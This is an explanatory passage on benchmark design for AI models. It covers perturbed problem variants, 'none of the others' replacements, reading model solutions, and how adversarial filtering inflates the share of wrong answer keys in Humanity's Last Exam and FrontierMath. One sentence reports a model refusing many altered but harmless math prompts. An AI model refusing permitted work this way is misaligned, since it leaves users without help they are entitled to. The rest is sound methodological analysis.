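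Variants that change only the wording give mixed results for newer models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of text change to AIME problems and found that leading models mostly kept their accuracy, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Some open-weight models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. Refusals and trouble reading garbled text both lower the score, but neither is a sign of a shortcut.

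In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) write olympiad problems as templates, each with code that computes the answer, so they can generate as many variants as they like. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent on one problem after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60 to 30 percent on another after typing errors were added. These problems were chosen to show that large drops happen, so they don't show how common such drops are. Large gaps can also arise by chance when there are few runs. If a model solves a problem in ten runs out of ten and its variant in six out of ten, a gap that large in that direction would arise about 4 percent of the time if the two were equally hard. A tester who tries many variants will see several such gaps by chance.

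#### Conditions that reverse the answer

Two cars start 300 kilometers apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometers per hour. When do they meet? In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one phrase in this problem so that the cars drive away from each other and never meet. On 158 pairs of simple Chinese text problems like this, accuracy fell from the original to the altered versions, from 86 to 23 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 86 to 30 percent for OpenAI's o1.

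A model might reasonably treat the odd phrase as a typo and answer the usual question. When the researchers told models that the problems were correct and should be read literally, o1's score rose to 41 percent and DeepSeek-R1's only to 26, so this explains at most a small part of the drop. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar weakness in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 75 to 41 percent when it had to reason from premises that contradicted known facts. All these models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

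Huang and colleagues also made a second set of variants, in which a small change in wording makes the original method fail. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the variant, the three speak in a set order, and consecutive speakers must sit next to each other. The answer is 1/36, because the person in the middle has to speak second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of the others it ignored the order and answered 1/12. Across the whole set, o1-mini's score fell to 78 percent.

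#### Harder variants

o1-mini's drop of 16 points doesn't mean that it had used shortcuts on 16 percent of the original problems. Huang and colleagues deliberately made these variants require deeper skills, so a model that had reasoned soundly on every original would also lose points. They looked at 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 percent to memorized methods that no longer applied. The rest were other kinds of mistakes.

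When models score lower on a rewritten problem, added difficulty can account for much of the drop, even if researchers tried to hold difficulty constant. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition so that the setting and the answer changed but the plan of the proof didn't. Eighteen models scored an average of about 10 points lower on the rewritten problems. Another model then compared the difficulty of each pair without being shown which problem was the original or how the models had scored. It rated 537 pairs equally hard, and on those the average loss was only 3.4 points. On the remaining pairs, nearly all of which it rated harder after rewriting, the average loss must have been about 17 points.

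The models had also solved fewer of the 537 originals, so their scores had less room to fall. Relative to their original scores, the models dropped about 16 percent on the equally hard pairs and 35 percent overall. Even the smaller drop could come from the models remembering the originals rather than from a flaw in how the originals were designed.

The same experiment shows why a tester shouldn't judge an item from one run of each version. When Hao and colleagues changed only the variable names, the typical model missed about 40 percent of the problems it had originally solved. Overall scores fell by only a few points, so the models must also have solved many problems they had missed before, and most of the changes in both directions were probably luck.

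A tester can separate the effect of removing a cue from the effect of added difficulty by making the same kind of change to items that never had the cue. Suppose a model falls from 90 to 60 percent on the suspect items and from 90 to 75 percent on the others. Then only 15 of the 30 points are evidence that the model relied on the cue. The domino item with at most six upright dominoes needs this comparison because even a solver who doesn't use the shortcut must take an extra step to exclude ten of the tilings.

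#### Replacing the key with "none of the others"

For multiple-choice items, testers can replace the correct answer with "none of the other answers". This removes the familiar phrase that a solver might have looked for instead of working out the answer. A solver who does work it out won't find it among the options and should choose the new one.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to 100 medical exam questions. A clinician reviewed the changed questions, and the researchers kept only the 68 for which the new option was correct. On these, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent, GPT-4o's from 85 to 49 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81 to 43. The 32 discarded questions show the risk of making this change without an expert, because "best answer" questions often have a second-best option that becomes defensible once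 the best one is removed.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same replacement in more than 13,000 MMLU questions and in 950 questions from a university-entrance test that had never been public. On average, models lost 57 percent of their accuracy on MMLU and 50 percent on the private test. Memorized questions can't explain most of the loss on MMLU, since the loss was nearly as large on the private test.

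Some models did worse than blind guessing, however, which losing a cue wouldn't cause. The researchers suggest that those models had learned from other exams that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. If so, the replacement removes one cue and adds another that points away from the correct answer. A tester can measure the new cue's effect by also replacing a distractor with the phrase in some items.

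The replacement wouldn't even fix the domino item, because a solver who expects a Fibonacci number will see that 72, 96 and 120 aren't Fibonacci numbers and correctly choose "none of the others".

### Reading the solutions

Reading solutions can reveal how a model reached its answer, which a score doesn't show. Epoch AI did this with a 2025 AIME problem about where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. Because the parabola is symmetric, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection, and a solver who notices this only needs to find where the parabola crosses the mirror line. Models instead wrote out the equation of the rotated curve and solved a fourth-degree equation. Their solutions are valid, but they show that the item doesn't test whether solvers notice the symmetry, even if its writer meant it to.

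A reader can also catch arguments that don't support their answers. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which flawed medical reasoning led to the right answer, and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one. For the domino item, a solution might list 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, note that these are Fibonacci numbers and continue the sequence to 89. One such solution is enough to show that the item accepts a pattern without an argument.

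A sound solution is weaker evidence that the item has no shortcut. The argument about the last column takes two sentences and appears in many textbooks, so a model could produce 89 from memory and add the argument afterwards. This matters if testers want to know how the model would handle a tiling problem that isn't in any textbook.

There is good evidence that some models rely on their written reasoning to reach an answer. *Ceiling of a Task* also shuffled the tokens in that reasoning before the model answered. Accuracy fell to the same level as with no reasoning, even though the right answer still appeared in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled texts. Those models needed the steps in order and weren't just copying an answer from the text.

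It is harder to assume that a written solution shows how a model found its answer when the model can do half an hour of a person's work silently. Testers can compare the written solution with the model's immediate answers to the same item. If the model gives the keyed answer only when it can write, the writing probably contributes something, though it may still leave out a guess made along the way. If the model gives the keyed answer equally often without writing, the solution may correctly explain the answer, but it can't show how the model found it.

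Researchers have also tried to tell sound solutions from fragile ones by looking inside the model. Štefánik and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to predict whether a model with 8 billion parameters would still solve a problem after the problem was changed. One used the model's internal activity as it finished reading the problem and was right 58 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The other used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned and was right 69 percent of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

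## What goes wrong when only items that models fail are kept

Giving each draft item to several AI models and discarding it if they answer correctly is faster than having people check for shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used this method, called *adversarial filtering*, to build Humanity's Last Exam. It removes many items that have shortcuts, but it also raises the share of items with a wrong answer key, because even a solver that reasons perfectly will be marked wrong on those.

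### Filtering by models and filtering by people

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) kept a short-answer item only if every model got it wrong. It kept a multiple-choice item even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed correctly by luck. If five models guess at random among five options, this allowance raises the chance of keeping the item from 33 percent to 74 percent.

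According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

The great advantage of this filter is that nobody has to know what the shortcut is. If models answer correctly by picking the odd one out or by guessing 1, the filter removes the item. The organizers also encouraged authors to change an item, for example by adding options, when a model got it right through faulty reasoning.

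Filtering out items that models answer correctly protects only against the shortcuts those models use, and only if the shortcuts work fairly reliably. If each of five models has a 20 percent chance of guessing the right answer, all five will miss the item about a third of the time, and it will be kept. Newer models can also find cues that older ones missed, as happened with the Ukrainian law questions that had passed a filter based on Claude Haiku. HellaSwag used adversarial filtering in 2019 to choose its wrong options, and later models could still answer many of its items without seeing the question.

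GPQA tested difficulty on people rather than on models. Skilled non-experts with unlimited web access got 34 percent right and experts got 65 percent, according to labindex, a website that describes AI benchmarks. Blind guessing would get 25 percent, so by the guessing formula the non-experts could answer about 12 percent of the questions without guessing and the experts about 53 percent.

Testing questions on both experts and non-experts helps to expose wrong keys. Experts should do better than non-experts on a hard but sound question, while a wrong key makes both fail. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam had no solvers who were expected to succeed. GPQA uses both groups, but its non-experts, who search the web, may not notice the cues that a model would use. The method also misses some errors, and labindex cites an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of GPQA's questions are invalid.

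### Why wrong keys accumulate

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 drafts, and 5 percent have wrong answer keys. The models solve 80 percent of the sound drafts and never match a wrong key. The filter then removes 7,600 of the 9,500 sound drafts and none of the 500 with wrong keys. About 21 percent of the remaining 2,400 items have wrong keys.

In general, if e is the share of drafts with wrong keys and m is the share of sound drafts that the models solve, the share of wrong keys among the surviving items is

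e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − m)).

The better the models, the worse the result:

| Sound drafts the models solve | Sound items left | Items left with wrong keys | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

Models sometimes match a wrong key, especially when the item's author has made a common mistake, and the filter then removes that item. But if the models matched a fifth of the wrong keys in the 80 percent case, 17 percent of the surviving items would still have wrong keys.

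Even careful authors can't fully solve the problem of wrong answer keys. If models solve 95 percent of the sound drafts, authors can give the wrong key in no more than about 1 in 380 drafts to keep wrong keys below 5 percent of the final set.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the models failed about 19 percent of the draft questions, and only those went to reviewers. If 5 percent of the drafts had wrong answer keys and the models' answers matched none of those keys, 27 percent of the questions that reached reviewers would have had wrong keys. The real share of drafts with wrong keys is unknown, and reviewers later rejected most of the questions they received, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could have been.

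### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got one to three reviews in the first round. But they didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Such a light check would be risky for any set of expert questions, and riskier after filtering has raised the share of questions with errors.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company then used human review and AI analysis to check the answers against published research, and judged about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

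Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, report lower figures from their own checks. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4 percent of the public questions, and on about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent figure rises to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

One argument is that a single reviewer can easily reject a correct answer key. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others didn't. Some questions also draw on contributors' hands-on research, which the literature may not cover.

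The first argument is a good reason to use several reviewers. The second is less reassuring, because if nobody can check an answer against published work, the answer key depends on one contributor's word.

The audits also measured different things. A key can conflict with published papers and still be right, and experts can disagree about a key that is wrong. But the makers' figures are close to the rate that Yeadon and colleagues found, which was 16 wrong keys among 99 physics questions. The original exam probably had an error rate of around one in six, at least in the sciences. None of these audits covered the discarded drafts, so we can't tell from them how much of the error came from the filter and how much from the light review.

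At that error rate, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score only about 83 percent. As models improve, wrong keys make up a larger share of the remaining failures, rising from about two in nine when a model scores 25 percent to two in three when it scores 75 percent. A score well above 83 percent would suggest that the model had learned the wrong keys.

The makers responded with HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating, and later with HLE-Diamond. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an outside effort to check the questions and repair the faulty ones.

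HLE-Diamond's makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities and kept 1,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The other 1,500 weren't necessarily wrong, since a question can also be too easy or too similar to another. The share of questions with an image also rose, from about 14 percent in the original set to 27 percent in HLE-Diamond, so a difference between a model's scores on the two versions doesn't show the effect of the corrections alone.

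### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath had an even larger share of errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all before the scores changed. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent.

The hardest problems had a slightly lower error rate than the rest. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38 percent) and 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1–3 (43 percent). But it removed 14 percent of the Tier 4 problems and fewer than 2 percent of the others, perhaps because errors in research-level problems are harder to repair.

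Epoch AI gives these counts in its notices without explaining how the errors arose. The errors may be unrelated to adversarial filtering. Reviewers who don't work through a problem that takes hours to solve could easily miss a mistake in it.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the revision, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. This would be expected if wrong answer keys had lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. Suppose wrong keys make 42 percent of the problems impossible to get right, and two models can solve 80 and 60 percent of the problems. They will score about 46 and 35 percent, in the right order but much closer together than they should be.

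In 2025, GPT-5 ran 32 times on the private problems in Tiers 1–3 and never solved 54 percent of them. If every error in the problems in those tiers had made the answer in the key impossible to reach, such errors would explain nearly four-fifths of these failures. The true share is probably lower, because an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

Some of the ten unsolved problems that GPT-5 failed another 100 times may also have had wrong answer keys. On a problem with a wrong key, a correct guess would be marked wrong, so these failures are weaker evidence than they seemed that FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess.

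### Hard to guess means hard to check

A reviewer can reject a wrong answer key at a glance only if they already know something about the answer. For example, they can reject 5/4 as a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. A solver can use the same knowledge to guess. FrontierMath uses guessproof answers, so its reviewers can't make this kind of quick check.

At the other extreme, Kelly and colleagues chose questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that are easy to explain, straightforward for people to solve and surprising for a model to fail. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Anyone can check the answer, 4, in seconds, but it is also easy to guess. Grouping the questions in fours makes guessing less effective. If a guess is right one time in five on each question, all four guesses are right only once in 625.

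For expert problems with unpredictable answers, the only real way to check an answer is usually to solve the problem again. At five hours each, solving all 338 remaining FrontierMath problems again would take one person 1,690 hours, or about 42 working weeks, and no single person has the expertise to solve them all.

Some answers are hard to guess but easy to check. Few people would guess which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633, but a reviewer can confirm the answer, 89 and 97, with one multiplication. Writers can look for similar questions in other fields, though many important questions can't take this form.

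### What else the filter selects

Adversarial filtering also favors obscure facts, because a model can fail a question that requires no reasoning. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail region supports. A model may fail it only because its training data didn't cover that bone. The exam's guidelines allowed questions about highly specific knowledge, such as trivia and local customs.

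The hummingbird question also shows that a guessable item can pass the filter. The answer is presumably a small whole number, so a model with several attempts has a good chance of guessing it. The item is still kept as long as the models' first guesses are wrong.

The $500,000 prize pool gave contributors a reason to look for whatever made the models fail. It paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. If the models answered a question correctly, its author could make the problem harder or just make the wording more confusing. If each rewording had a 10 percent chance of making the models fail without making the problem any harder, an author who tried ten versions would have about a 65 percent chance of success. Questions with two reasonable readings are especially likely to pass the filter, since the models fail whenever they choose the reading the author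 didn't intend.

If the models used for filtering share a weakness, the final test will contain many items that trigger it, and models from other companies will look better by comparison. In the extreme case, two equally good models never fail on the same correctly keyed item. If testers filter with only the first model, it will score about zero on the remaining items, while the second will solve all of those with a correct answer key.

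Humanity's Last Exam seems to have largely avoided this problem. DeepSeek R1, which came out after contributors had written the questions, scored 8.5 percent on those without images, close to the 8.0 percent that OpenAI's o1 scored on the whole exam. The comparison is rough, though, and every model failed some of the questions because the answer keys were wrong.

Finally, the scores no longer measure how often models fail at expert questions in general. In the example with 10,000 drafts, the models could solve 80 percent of the sound ones and still score close to zero on the finished test. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes the low initial scores as "partially by design" and cautions against reading much into small changes near zero.

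### Keeping wrong keys out

The most effective remedy is to have a second expert solve each item without seeing the answer key. Suppose the second expert correctly solves 90 percent of the sound drafts and repeats the author's mistake on 1 percent of the drafts with wrong keys. If testers keep only the items on which the two experts agree, then apply a filter that removes 95 percent of the sound ones, about 428 sound items and 5 with wrong keys remain. Wrong keys then make up 1.2 percent of the set, compared with 51 percent without the second expert.

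This works only if the experts make different mistakes. If the second expert repeats the author's mistake on 20 percent of the bad drafts, because the wording misleads them both or they rely on the same faulty textbook, 19 percent of the final items will have wrong keys. Experts also make mistakes when the key is right, so testers should discuss disagreements before discarding an item.

For many items in mathematics and physics, a computer can check the key by a separate method. Take the question about covering a 2 by 200 board with dominoes, at most six of them upright. The number of upright dominoes must be 0, 2, 4 or 6, and counting the ways to arrange them in each case gives

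1 + 5,050 + 4,249,575 + 1,429,840,335 = 1,434,094,961.

A program that goes through the board column by column should give the same total. The writer can also list every covering of the 2 by 10 board, where the same method gives 1 + 15 + 35 + 28 = 79. These checks catch errors in the calculation but not in the wording. If the item says "fewer than six" where the writer meant "at most six", both methods will give the same total, but it will be wrong for the item as written.

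Testers can check the keys before or after filtering. If a check catches 80 percent of the wrong keys either way, the final share of errors is the same. Checking afterwards takes much less work, with 975 items to examine instead of 10,000 in the 95 percent case. But if testers check first, reviewers don't yet know that the models failed, which they might take as a sign that the item is deep. Checking first also gives testers a sound, unfiltered set on which to measure how often models really fail. Either way, an item needs another check if its author rewords it after the first.

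A finished test can be filtered less strictly, as with CritPt, the set of research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in its second version, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If one of the 70 had a wrong key and stayed in the subset, the share of wrong keys would rise only from 1.4 to 2.5 percent. The subset also keeps problems that some models solve and others don't, and each model that independently reaches the key is some evidence that the key is right.

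The problems that no model ever solves need the closest look, particularly if models from different companies agree on an answer that differs from the key. Testers should then ask an expert who has seen neither answer to solve the problem from the beginning. They shouldn't simply change the key to match the models, because the models may share a mistake, and the change would raise all their scores.
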